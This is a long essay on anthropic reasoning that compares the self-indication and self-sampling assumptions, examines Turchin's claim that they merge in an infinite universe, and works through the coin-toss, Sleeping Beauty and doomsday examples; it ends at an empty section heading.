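# The argument that SIA becomes SSA in a large multiverse

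## The two rules, and a small universe where they nearly agree

Anthropic reasoning is the part of probability theory and philosophy that deals with evidence about one's own existence and place in the world. It matters when hypotheses differ over how many observers there are or what they see, as in cosmology, estimates of how common life is, and arguments about how long humanity will last. The two main rules are the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA), both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom around 2000. They often give very different answers to the same question, but some writers hold that the difference almost disappears if reality is large enough to contain every possible observer. Whether that is right depends on exactly where the rules differ, which can be shown with a single coin toss.

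### One coin, one or two observers

Suppose a fair coin toss creates one observer if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each observer wakes in an identical room and knows the set-up, but cannot tell how the coin landed or whether anyone else is there. If you are one of these observers, how probable is heads?

The wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* works through this case. Under SIA, you reason as if you were "randomly selected from the set of all possible observers", with each weighted by the probability that they exist. There are three possible observers here: one on heads and two on tails. Each has a one-half chance of existing, so you give each the same credence. Heads therefore gets 1/3 and tails 2/3.

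SSA restricts the draw to observers who actually exist. Bostrom's formulation, in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, is that each observer should reason as though drawn at random from everyone in his or her reference class. Take the reference class to be everyone the coin creates. On heads you would certainly find yourself in a room like this one, and on tails you would too, so your waking tells you nothing about the coin. Heads stays at 1/2, and the two observers on tails get 1/4 each. (The same split produces the rival "thirder" and "halfer" answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, as *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) notes.)

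### The formulas

To put the rules in general form, let a world be one complete hypothesis about everything that exists. Even a multiverse of countless separate universes counts as a single world. Write N(e) for the number of observers in a world who are in your situation, meaning that their experiences and memories match yours exactly. Write N(R) for the number in the reference class R, the set of observers from which SSA tells you to regard yourself as randomly drawn. Each rule starts from the prior, the probability you would give a world before taking your own existence into account, and turns it into a new weight:

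- SIA: prior × N(e)
- SSA: prior × N(e) / N(R)

You then rescale the weights so they add up to one. In the coin toss, N(e) and N(R) are both 1 on heads and 2 on tails. The SIA weights are therefore 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails, and the SSA weights are 1/2 for each.

Bostrom argues in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* that cosmology needs something like the fraction in the SSA formula. He compares a theory on which the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, with a theory on which it is 3.1 kelvin. In a big enough cosmos, somebody will record 2.7 whichever theory is true, if only because a few observers are deluded or live in a freak thermal fluctuation. Knowing only that someone has recorded 2.7 therefore doesn't help us choose between the theories. We need to compare the proportion of observers who record it, which is close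 to one on the first theory and tiny on the second.

Suppose both theories imply a million observers. If the true temperature is 2.7, then 999,999 of them record 2.7, and if it is not, only one does. SSA uses the fraction of observers who record 2.7 (999,999 millionths against one millionth), while SIA uses their number (999,999 against 1), so the ratio is 999,999 to 1 under both rules.

SIA weights each world by its SSA weight multiplied by N(R). If N(R) is the same in every world under consideration, this factor cancels when you rescale the weights, and the two rules agree exactly. Otherwise, SIA gives the more populous worlds more weight than SSA does, in direct proportion to N(R).

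The rules also agree about your place within a world, so they disagree only about which world is the real one. Suppose you learn that the coin landed tails. Only one world is left, so its weight rescales to one under either formula. Both rules then divide your credence evenly among the N(e) observers you might be, giving 1/2 to each room.

### Choosing the reference class

To use SSA, someone has to decide who belongs in R, a difficulty that SIA avoids. Suppose the coin example also includes 98 bystanders who exist however the coin lands and who know that they are not in the rooms. If R includes them, you are one of 99 observers on heads, and on tails two of the 100 observers are in your situation. The weights are now in the ratio 1/99 to 2/100, so the SSA probability of heads falls from 50% to about 33.6%, close to the SIA answer, even though the coin and the rooms have not changed.

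If the reference class includes only observers in exactly your situation, N(e)/N(R) equals one in every world that contains you, and SSA can no longer favour the 2.7 kelvin theory over its rival. The class has to be wider than that, but there is no agreed account of how much wider. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which examines a rule containing an SSA-style factor, concludes that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions so long as the class is large enough for the question. The bystanders are a small example of this. With 98 of them the answer is already near one third, and adding 98 million more would barely change it.

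Under SIA, the choice of reference class R doesn't matter as long as R includes everyone whose experience you could not distinguish from your own. *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter* gives a short proof for finite cases. SIA weights each world by N(R), since a world with more members of the class has more observers you might be. Updating on your actual experience then multiplies that weight by N(e)/N(R), so N(R) cancels and only N(e) is left.

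The proof also clears up a confusion over names. Bostrom originally used "SIA" only for the opening step, which favours worlds with many observers. Most writers now use "SIA" for the combination he called SSA+SIA.

### What each rule costs

Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Bostrom objects to SIA with a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence supports both equally. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists that they don't need an experiment to decide between the theories, because SIA already makes the one with more observers a trillion times more probable.

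The doomsday argument counts against SSA. Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion or 200 trillion people in all, the figures Bostrom uses in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, and that you are among the first 200 billion. You were certain to be among them if the total is 200 billion, but had only a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is 200 trillion. With all humans as the reference class, SSA therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand. Bostrom stresses that the final odds also depend on your prior, which must be based on ordinary evidence about war, disease and meteors. SIA yields no such shift, because 200 billion people are in that position whichever total is correct.

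### Three rooms

The presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument both compare worlds with very different populations. Stuart Armstrong worked out a case where the possible populations differ little. A universe consists of three rooms, and each room has an independent 1/1000 chance of containing an observer. You are an observer in one of them. How many observers should you expect there to be?

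If every outcome occurred exactly as often as its probability implies, about 997 million of a billion such universes would be empty. The rest would divide as follows, with everyone who exists counted in the reference class.

| Observers in the universe | Universes out of a billion | SSA probability | SIA probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,994,003 | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| 2 | 2,997 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
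| 3 | 1 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% |

We get the SSA column by discarding the empty universes and rescaling the rest. For the SIA column, we multiply each row by its number of observers before rescaling. The expected number of observers is 1.001 under SSA and 1.002 under SIA.

The figures are close because observers are rare. The rules differ by the factor N(R), which here is the number of observers in the universe, and nearly every universe that has observers has only one. SIA doubles the weight of universes with two observers and triples the weight of the universe with three, but these are so rare that the extra weight hardly changes the probabilities. The result also depends on observers existing independently of one another. Armstrong had in mind something like separate galactic civilisations, and pointed out that the result does not carry over to observers whose existence is linked. For example,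 if you are alive, your parents very probably were too.

The two rules nearly agree on the total number of observers to expect, but they differ by a factor of two on the number of other observers, with SIA giving 0.002 and SSA 0.001. Both sets of probabilities match a frequency, although one commenter on Armstrong's calculation held that only one set matches what you would find if you repeatedly opened the other two rooms, and asked what the other set could describe. SIA's probabilities match frequencies among observers, and 99.80% of the 3,000,000 observers in the billion universes are alone. SSA's match frequencies among inhabited universes, and 99.90% of the 2,997,001 inhabited universes hold a single observer.

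Another commenter objected that in a large system a low chance per room is not enough, and that the expected number of observers in the whole system must also be close to zero. That is true of Armstrong's route to agreement, which relies on observers being rare. With a thousand rooms and a 1/1000 chance for each, the expected totals are 2.00 under SIA and 1.58 under SSA, which are not close. With a million rooms and the same chance for each, they are about 1,001 and 1,000. The rules are close again in proportion, but this time because chance variations even out over so many rooms, not because observers are rare. Practically every such universe has roughly a thousand observers, so N(R) is again nearly constant.

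### When the chance of life is unknown

All of these figures take the chance per room as given, and the main objection in the discussion was to that assumption. In practice we do not know how likely life is. The objector argued that if we give even a little credence to models on which it is common, SIA will shift us strongly towards them. The objector compared Armstrong's example to assuming that a coin is fair, watching it land heads a trillion times, and still putting the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. That answer follows if the coin is fair, but anyone who saw such a run would stop assuming that it was.

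With a million rooms, the two rules can give very different answers. If you start with 99% credence in a model where each room has a 1/1000 chance of an observer, and 1% in a model where every room has one, SIA multiplies each credence by the model's expected number of observers. The weights are 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the second model rises from 1% to 91%. Under SSA it stays at 1%, because both models make it practically certain that someone exists, and everyone who exists is in your situation. The expected number of observers is about 910,000 under SIA and 11,000 under SSA.

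In Armstrong's three-room universe, the same two models lead to a milder disagreement, 91% against 77%. An inhabited universe is unlikely there if life is rare, so SSA also shifts credence towards abundant life. In a large universe, somebody was bound to exist on either model, so this shift disappears and the gap widens.

Research on extraterrestrial life involves an unknown rate of this sort. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses SIA to make predictions about civilisations that expand across cosmological distances, and is somewhat more optimistic about detecting them than SSA-based estimates are. Its predictions also depend far less on prior assumptions about how often civilisations appear. A supporter of SIA will count that as a strength, but it happens for the same reason that the presumptuous philosopher is so confident, which is that the number of observers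 can outweigh prior beliefs.

Armstrong accepted the objection and replied that he was making only the small point that the two rules differ little in some models. He thought the result might be useful in the case of the presumptuous philosopher. He suggested that if such philosophers are rare, anthropic decision theory may lead even selfless ones towards SSA.

Another comment in the same discussion made a much bolder claim, that in multiverses SSA and the newer SIA "are the same thing". The commenter saw no reason to believe SIA in Bostrom's original sense, which only favors worlds with more observers, but found the combined rule appealing because it amounts to treating oneself as a random draw from all possible observers. The reasoning is presumably that SSA draws from actual observers and the newer SIA from possible ones, so if every possible observer is actual, both draw from the same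 pool.

The comment included no calculation. According to the formulas, its claim holds only if N(R) is the same in every multiverse you think might be the real one, a condition missing from the comment. The million rooms don't meet this condition. Both models have many observers, but one has a thousand times as many as the other, and SIA and SSA differ by 90 percentage points.

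## The argument from a universe that contains every possible observer

Alexey Turchin, who writes about anthropics and risks to human survival, has tried to supply the missing argument. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, put the thesis in one line: "SIA collapses into SSA in an infinitely large universe." He later set out the reasoning at more length, and it comes down to four steps:

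1. A large enough universe contains every possible observer, including exact copies of you.
2. You were therefore bound to exist somewhere, so the fact that you exist tells you nothing further about the world.
3. Since no possible observer is missing, drawing yourself from all possible observers (as SIA recommends) is the same as drawing yourself from all actual ones (as SSA recommends).
4. SIA therefore becomes SSA, with your exact copies as the reference class.

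Turchin explains step 2 with a deck of cards. If you name a card in advance and someone then draws it, that is some evidence that they have drawn many times. But if you already know that they went through the whole deck, the appearance of your card gives you no new information. SIA treats your existence like the drawing of the named card, as evidence that there were many chances for you to exist. A universe that contains every possible observer is like the fully drawn deck, so your existence there gives you no new information either.

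After step 4, the remaining question is where you are. Copies of you live in many different places, and you are most likely to be where most of them are. Turchin describes this as a change from a Bayesian rule for weighing hypotheses about the world to a frequentist rule for working out your probable surroundings in a world whose make-up you already know. He also thinks this eliminates thought experiments in which a coin toss determines who will exist, because the coin lands both ways in a universe that contains every possible observer.

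In 2020 he used the collapse of SIA into SSA to justify reasoning as if SIA were true, whichever rule is correct. Later he concluded that SIA makes almost no difference. The two conclusions are compatible because both rules assign the same probabilities to your place within a world.

### Does a large universe contain everyone?

The best support for step 1 is that anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen eventually, given enough independent tries. Turchin calls this the law of large numbers. Suppose each region of space has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of containing a copy of you. Among 10¹⁰² independent regions, the chance that none contains a copy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and with infinitely many regions it is zero. This argument requires that the chance be above zero and not dwindle from one region to the next, and that the regions vary independently.

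One of Turchin's critics used random walks to show why a dwindling chance matters. Someone who takes random steps forever on a flat grid will visit every point. On a three-dimensional grid, the walker will miss most points, even though each had some chance of a visit at the start, because the walker tends to drift away and not come back.

Cosmology gives some reason to think that distant regions do vary independently. On most versions of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, space is infinite. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that under these theories no tight link forces distant parts of the universe to be alike or different. Neal concludes that if such a theory is right, we should expect every possible observer to exist infinitely many times.

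Turchin's appeal to the Poincaré recurrence theorem is much weaker. According to the theorem, a system confined to a finite range of states will, given enough time, return very close to almost any state it starts from. It doesn't follow that the system will pass through every other state. An endlessly expanding universe also isn't confined to a finite range of states, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

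He also mentions Boltzmann brains, observers that form when particles come together by chance. In principle, a fluctuation could produce a brain with any memories, including observers too strange for evolution to produce. But the idea relies on speculative physics, and most such brains would last only a moment and be wrong about nearly everything. Step 1 may not need Boltzmann brains for someone like you. Neal thinks a duplicate of you is more likely to arise by ordinary biology on another planet.

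Estimates of how large the universe must be to contain every possible observer are very far apart. Turchin cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who counted the ways atoms can be arranged and put your nearest exact copy at about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. Neal made a rough lower estimate by counting memories. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and if each stores a single bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. The observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers over its whole history, even if every star has an inhabited planet, so the whole universe would have to be about 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the observable part. The gap between the estimates makes little difference to step 1, because neither is evidence that the universe is that big.

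Several people who discussed the argument with Turchin rejected step 1. One pointed out that an infinite set of universes could leave out any given observer, just as the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 leave out the number 2. Turchin accepted the mathematics, but replied that a physical system is chaotic and so has some chance of producing any possible outcome. Another critic objected that chaos means small differences at the start grow into large ones later, and that a chaotic system may still never enter some states. Some states remain impossible even if the laws of physics involve real chance.

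Turchin made a better case when he narrowed the claim to observers with finite minds. He said his argument required every possible state of such an observer to exist, but not every physical state. He compared a finite mind to a computer program of limited length, which a process that writes random files would eventually produce. A critic objected that the program would first need a computer to run on, which makes the mind less likely. Turchin thought that computers of some kind would appear in many places anyway.

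There was also a dispute over the word "possible". Turchin took SIA's "possible observers" to mean physically possible ones. In his example, we can imagine a world in which billions of trolls live on every planet, but there is no physical basis for it.

With these restrictions, step 1 is plausible. There are only finitely many minds below a given size, and if each has a fixed, nonzero chance of appearing in each of infinitely many independent regions, all of them will appear. The problem is now step 3, because which minds are physically possible depends on the laws of nature, and we are not certain what those laws are. SIA's possible observers include people who would exist only under laws that turn out to be wrong, so not all of these observers are actual.

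Step 2 needs much less than step 1 provides. It requires only that somebody with exactly your experience exists on every hypothesis you are considering, whether or not trolls or any other observers exist.

### Where life is easiest

Turchin's main example is abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Suppose first that there is a single finite universe, and that two hypotheses about it seem equally likely. On the first, life begins on one planet in ten, and on the second, it begins on one in a billion. If every planet with life has the same small chance of producing someone like you, SIA makes the first hypothesis 100 million times as probable as the second, just as it favoured abundant life in the million rooms. The conclusion that life starts easily everywhere is about a global fact, meaning one that is the same throughout a world.

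Now suppose that a multiverse contains both kinds of universe, and that life starts easily in only one universe in a thousand. About 100,000 of your copies live in the universes where life starts easily for every one that lives elsewhere, so you can be confident that you are in one of those universes. SSA leads to this conclusion too, which concerns a local fact, one that varies from place to place within a multiverse.

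But this doesn't establish how often life begins in the universes where it begins most easily. Turchin allows that even there, it might begin on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰. He had seen a similar figure in work by the astronomer Tomonori Totani, who estimated how rarely random chemistry would assemble the first self-copying strand of RNA. If that is the highest rate in the multiverse, you can live in one of the most favourable universes and still have no neighbours in the observable universe, whereas under finite-world SIA you would expect many.

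Turchin corrected "where life is easiest" in the 2020 paper. You should expect to be in the kind of universe that contains the most copies of you in total, which depends on how common that kind is as well as how much life each such universe holds. Similarly, most people live outside Hong Kong, even though it is extremely crowded.

The paper applies this to panspermia, the spread of life from one star system to another on comets and debris. Suppose panspermia gives a galaxy 10 billion planets with life instead of one. If a tenth of the universes with life allow panspermia, you are almost certainly in one that does. If only one in a trillion allows it, your chance is about 1%.

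### Octopuses, bacteria and full non-indexical conditioning

Another participant held that SIA favours all multiverse theories because they greatly increase the number of observers. Neal replied that it favours only those that could produce you. Suppose a theory adds a vast number of universes in which intelligent octopuses can evolve but two-legged creatures cannot. Under SIA, the octopuses make no difference, and neither does the choice of reference class, because only observers in your situation count.

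The other participant answered that some octopuses would make a difference, such as octopus brains in vats that have the experience of being human. Neal agreed that the experience matters, not the body.

Neal's paper contains a similar example about whether bacteria, which outnumber humans on Earth by about 10²¹ to one, are intelligent. If you favour theories with many observers, you should multiply the odds that they are by 10²¹, then divide by the same number when you notice that you are not a bacterium. SSA, with all intelligent beings as the reference class, includes only the division. It therefore makes you far more confident that bacteria are not intelligent, merely because you are human, and Neal thinks this is the presumptuous conclusion.

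Neal instead proposes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which avoids raising a probability and then lowering it again. You take into account everything you know, including all your memories, except the "indexical" fact that the memories are yours. Your evidence is then that *someone* has exactly this experience, and you favour theories according to how probable they make that evidence.

The details of your life usually make up for whatever this leaves out. Suppose an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and has each of them toss a coin three times in private. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that someone got this sequence, a group of 20 is about seven times as probable as a group of one.

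But you also know that this person is your age, went to a school like yours and shares your taste in food. The chance that any particular participant fits the whole description is tiny, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the number of participants. Having twenty participants is now 20 times as probable as having one, as it is under SIA. The same would be true if you had tossed three heads.

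FNC and SIA agree here because nobody else is likely to share all your memories. They give different answers when duplicates of you become common. Suppose one theory implies a thousand times as many observers as another, and each observer has the same small, independent chance of having exactly your experience. The last two columns show how strongly each rule favours the larger theory.

| Expected copies of you, smaller theory | Expected copies of you, larger theory | SIA | FNC |
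|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 999.5 times |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 times | 100.5 times |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 times | 1.00005 times |

In the last row, someone with your experience is almost certain to exist on either theory, so under FNC your experience hardly favors one theory over the other. In an infinite universe of the kind that inflation implies, it favors neither. Turchin's step 2 is therefore correct for FNC. It is much more doubtful for SIA, which depends on how many copies of you there are, not just on whether there is at least one.

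Neal treats this as a problem for FNC because it affects ordinary science as well. If someone with your memories is certain to exist whatever the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, your memory of measuring it at 2.7 kelvin is no evidence about the temperature. Turchin's version of SSA has the same problem, because a reference class of exact copies is too narrow for it to favour 2.7 kelvin over another temperature.

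Turchin could reply that the two theories do not really describe different worlds. He holds that if two hypotheses are both physically possible, both are true somewhere in the multiverse, and the only question is which region you are in. Most people who measure 2.7 kelvin live in regions where the temperature really is 2.7 kelvin. This reply works well for anything that varies between regions, but it doesn't settle global facts, such as how common each type of region is, and you need those facts to work out which region you are likely to be in.

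Neal's interim solution is to ignore infinity. Duplicates appear only in a universe unimaginably larger than the part we can see, and he doubts that our conclusions about the small region around us depend on whether the universe is that large or infinite. He argues that even an immortal who received news from ever more distant regions would probably not find a duplicate, because each new memory would make an exact match far rarer.

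### "And stops here"

Turchin concludes that SIA proves the universe is infinite "and stops here". The infinite universe follows because SIA multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of copies of you it contains. If a universe has a prior of only one in a trillion but contains 10³⁰ times as many copies of you as its rival, SIA still makes it about 10¹⁸ times as probable. However low the prior, a large enough number of copies will outweigh it, and an infinite universe has more copies than any finite one.

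FNC also favours an infinite universe over one a few billion light years across, but only by a limited amount, because extra size adds little support once a duplicate of you is nearly certain. Turchin's *The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics*, a catalogue of rules like SIA and SSA, quotes the writer Brian Tomasik's complaint that FNC implies we should be in an infinite universe but gives no further guidance, and Turchin takes much the same view of SIA.

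On his account, SIA stops there because of step 2. In an infinite universe your existence is no longer evidence, and you use SSA with your exact copies for everything else. The one exception he suggested is that SIA might favor a larger order of infinity over a smaller one. He gave bubble universes as an example of the larger, uncountable kind, but this looks like a mistake, because separate bubbles in an ordinary space can each be given a different whole number, even if there are infinitely many.

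In a shorter restatement, Turchin calls SIA self-defeating, because if it is valid then all possible minds exist, and if all possible minds exist then we can't use it. That is too strong, since a rule can lead to a true conclusion and have nothing to add afterwards. Turchin makes a better objection about the presumptuous philosopher, who seems to get knowledge of the cosmos as a "free lunch". This objection applies even more strongly to someone who infers an infinite universe from the bare fact of existing.

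Turchin responds that we can argue for the multiverse without SIA. One of his arguments uses what he calls "untypical SIA", which he regards as a theorem and not an assumption. Suppose someone has put an unknown number of minds at random into 99 red rooms and one green room. Turchin says that if you are in a red room you learn nothing, but if you are in the green room you can infer that there were many minds. With one mind, the chance that anybody ends up in the green room is 1%, while with 100 minds it is 63%.

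Neal's coin-tossing experiment shows why this is wrong. Like "someone tossed heads, tails, tails", "someone is in the green room" leaves out most of what you know. Your own chance of being put in the green room was 1% however many other minds there were. Under SSA, with all the minds as the reference class, your room's colour is not evidence of how many minds there are. Under SIA and FNC, you should favour a larger number, but just as strongly in a red room as in the green one.

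Turchin's real examples are better. He argues that since Earth is habitable, there are probably many planets that are not. Unlike the red rooms, planets where life failed have no people in them. If there were only a few planets and life rarely succeeded, there would probably be no observers, so SSA, SIA and FNC all favour a world with many planets. Turchin accepts that this shows only that there were very many attempts, not infinitely many. To argue that all possible minds exist, he adds that the process that makes planets will not stop because one of them turned out to be habitable.

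## Sleeping Beauty and doomsday repeated across many worlds

Turchin's argument concerns an infinite universe, where it is hard to say what counting observers means. In a multiverse made of finitely many copies of one experiment, we can count the observers and check whether SIA and SSA converge as the number of copies grows.

### A coin for every universe

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads she wakes once, on Monday. On tails she wakes on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening before the second. The question is what probability she should give heads when she wakes. The problem has the same structure as the coin toss that creates one observer or two, with awakenings in place of observers. SIA gives 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is all of Beauty's awakenings.

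Now suppose that n universes each contain a Beauty and a coin. The coins land independently, every awakening feels the same, and the reference class includes all of them. With two universes, the possibilities are:

| Coins | Prior | Awakenings | Share of awakenings that follow heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Both tails | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |

SSA averages the last column, weighting each row by its prior, which gives heads a probability of 1/4 + 1/6 + 0 = 5/12. SIA divides the expected number of awakenings that follow heads, which is one, by the expected total, which is three, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

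For n universes, the SIA calculation is n/2 divided by 3n/2, which is always 1/3. SSA takes an average of ratios, and the result depends on n. (The last column is for a different set-up, in which one coin settles every run.)

| Universes | SIA, either set-up | SSA, a coin for each universe | SSA, one coin for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.500 |
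| 100 | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.500 |

The methods differ because SSA counts an outcome with few awakenings as heavily as an equally probable one with many. When n is large, about half the coins land heads in practically every case, so about a third of the awakenings follow heads, and the average of the ratios is close to the ratio of the totals. As with the million rooms, N(R) varies little relative to its size. The two methods' answers still differ by roughly 4/(27n).

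So the two rules do converge here, but Turchin's slogan has the direction wrong, because SIA's answer stays the same and SSA's answer moves towards it. SIA still favours outcomes with more awakenings, but only very slightly. The expected number of heads is n/2 − 1/6 under SIA and n/2 under SSA, a difference of one-sixth however many coins there are.

The reference class matters too. Suppose each Beauty can see the number of her universe on the wall, and yours is 7. If the reference class is every awakening in every universe, the figures in the table don't change. But if it includes only your exact copies, as Turchin proposes, then only the one or two awakenings in universe 7 count, and SSA stays at 1/2 for every n. Turchin could answer that a large enough reality contains many other Beauties who see a 7, each with her own coin, so the experiment would still be repeated within his reference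 class.

### One coin for all of them

Suppose instead that a single toss settles what happens in all n universes. There are n awakenings if it lands heads and 2n if it lands tails, so SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3. Under SSA, the share of awakenings that follow heads is one if the coin lands heads and zero if it lands tails, which averages to 1/2. Neither probability depends on n.

The two rules converge as the number of independent coins grows. If ten coins each settle the outcome in 100,000 universes, there are more than a million awakenings, but SSA still gives 0.349, the same as with ten universes that each have their own coin.

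Even with independent coins, SSA and SIA can disagree if you are unsure of the coins' bias. Suppose each universe has its own coin, and all the coins have the same chance of landing heads, which you think is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. In a very large multiverse, nine of every 11 awakenings follow heads if the chance is 90%, and one of every 19 if it is 10%. SSA averages these fractions and gives heads a probability of about 0.435. SIA gives more weight to the 10% hypothesis, which produces 19 awakenings for every 11 on the other, so it gives 1/3 again, and adding more universes would not close the gap between the two answers.

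### Doomsday in many civilisations

SSA and SIA disagree about the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose you are the 100 billionth person born in your civilisation, and that civilisations have either 200 billion members in total or 200 trillion. If yours is the only civilisation and you start with even odds, SSA favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, while SIA leaves the odds even.

Suppose there are a thousand civilisations and you know that half are of each kind. Of the thousand people with your birth rank, 500 live in short-lived civilisations and 500 in long-lived ones, so both rules give even odds. SSA no longer produces a doomsday shift because nearly everybody lives in a long-lived civilisation, so before learning your rank you would have been 99.9% sure that you did too. Learning your rank then favours a short-lived civilisation by 1,000 to 1, which brings the odds back to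 even. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, show that this holds generally: if you know what fraction of civilisations are long-lived, that fraction is also the probability that yours is.

Finally, suppose that all thousand civilisations share one fate, and you don't know whether they are all short-lived or all long-lived. A thousand people have your rank in either case, so SIA still gives even odds. Under SSA, those thousand are among 200 trillion people if every civilisation is short-lived and among 200,000 trillion if every one is long-lived, so SSA gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short future, as it did with one civilisation.

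Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, named this result "universal doomsday". They argued that inflation, by making civilisations numerous, gives us reason to reject the doomsday argument about our own civilisation in particular and to conclude only that long-lived civilisations are very rare in the universe. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, agreed with the conclusion but not with how they reached it. Gerig held that birth rank bears on rival theories about how common long-lived civilisations are, such as that all civilisations are short-lived or that all are long-lived.

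Most people would put some credence on fractions between none and all. If every fraction is equally likely at the start, and a long-lived civilisation has R times as many people as a short-lived one, the formula in *Universal Doomsday* puts the chance of a long future at 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1). With R at 1,000, the cases compare as follows:

| What you believe at the start | Chance of a long future, SIA | Chance of a long future, SSA |
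|---|---|---|
| Half of civilisations are long-lived | 50% | 50% |
| Any fraction is equally likely | 50% | 14.4% |
| All or none are, with equal probability | 50% | 0.1% |

The result in the middle row is sensitive to the details of the model. Gerig and colleagues also modelled civilisations that face an unknown number of threats, where half the civilisations survive each one. Two versions of this model start with nearly the same chance of long-term survival, but SSA reduces it to about 2% in the first and four in a million in the second, which gives more probability to very large numbers of threats. SIA removes this reduction entirely, and the three physicists disagreed about whether to accept SIA.

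*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues against SSA with a case in which a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, a 2% chance. If the world would otherwise have a future a thousand times as populous as its past, a supporter of SSA who lives before the draw should be about 95% confident that the number will be 47. This conclusion seems absurd, as the paper argues.

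However, the result depends on there being only one civilisation. If there are two, each with its own device, the SSA probability of a 47 in yours falls to about 31%. With three it is below 4%, and with many it approaches 2%. If a single device threatens them all, the probability returns to 95%.

These figures assume that the reference class includes people born long after you. *Anthropics* points out that if it includes only exact copies of you, your evidence has a likelihood of one in any world that contains you and zero in any other, so the doomsday shift disappears. Turchin uses this narrower class, so his version of SSA agrees with SIA about doomsday even when all civilisations share one fate. It still disagrees with SIA about the shared coin, because Beauty's awakenings are exact copies of one another and there are twice as many on tails. His version also has the problem described earlier,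 that a measurement of 2.7 kelvin no longer favours the theory that predicts it.

### Local and global facts

How the coin landed in your universe is a local fact if each universe has its own coin, and a global fact if one coin determines the result for all of them. Once you know every global fact, only one world is possible, and SIA and SSA both spread your credence evenly over your copies in it. Having many independent coins with a known bias is almost like knowing every global fact, because you know roughly what proportion will land heads. If the coin is shared or the bias is unknown, several different worlds remain possible, and SIA and SSA can disagree.

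A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts imagined four boxes containing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of him. If all four boxes exist, 1,000 of the 1,111 copies are in the last one, so both SIA and SSA give a 90% probability that he is there. If only one box exists, and each is equally likely to be it, SIA still gives 90% for the last box, but SSA, with the copies as the reference class, gives 25%. The commenter wanted to use anthropic reasoning only to work out which region of the multiverse he was in, not to draw conclusions about the multiverse as a whole, and the two rules agree when used that way.

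But the limitation is serious, because local facts often depend on global ones. Whether your coin landed heads is a local fact, but SIA and SSA give it different probabilities in the mint example because they lead to different conclusions about how the mint made the coins. Likewise, you can't work out how likely your civilisation is to last without some view of how often civilisations last.

SIA and SSA agree about some global facts. *Anthropics over simplified* compares two explanations of why we see no aliens: the conditions for life are very rare, or a recurring disaster wipes out early life almost everywhere. Both theories leave Earth as the only inhabited planet within reach, so they predict the same population, and neither rule favors one over the other.

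### Whether there is a multiverse at all

The commenter dadadarren, who discussed octopuses with Neal, made a related objection to Turchin. According to dadadarren, it is no surprise that SIA and SSA agree once we assume a multiverse, because their disagreement is about whether one exists. SIA favours any theory that adds enough observers like you, whether through a huge universe, many quantum branches or computer simulations.

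Suppose there is either a single universe or a multiverse of a million universes, each with as many copies of you as the single universe would have, and you give the multiverse a prior probability of 0.1%. SIA raises that probability to 99.9%. SSA leaves it at 0.1%, provided that your copies make up the same fraction of the reference class on both theories. Assuming the multiverse from the start skips this disagreement between SIA and SSA.

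Turchin agreed, and repeated that SIA has no further use once it has proved the universe infinite. But in a finite multiverse, SIA can be used more than once. For example, one multiverse might have a single civilisation per galaxy and another of equal size might have a hundred, with every civilisation equally likely to contain someone like you. You are practically certain to exist in both, but SIA still favours the second by 100 to 1 because it contains 100 times as many copies of you. Turchin's reply therefore holds only if the number of copies is infinite and SIA cannot be used to compare one infinite multiverse with another.

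Turchin also discussed Sleeping Beauty, saying that for every world where the coin lands heads, there is an otherwise identical world where it lands tails. Dadadarren replied that SIA still gives heads a probability of 1/3, since there are two awakenings after tails for each one after heads, and that SSA now gives 1/3 as well. This is the case of many independent coins. Dadadarren accepts neither rule but thinks SIA is more consistent, except for the "free lunch" it gives theories with more observers.

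### Armstrong's two questions

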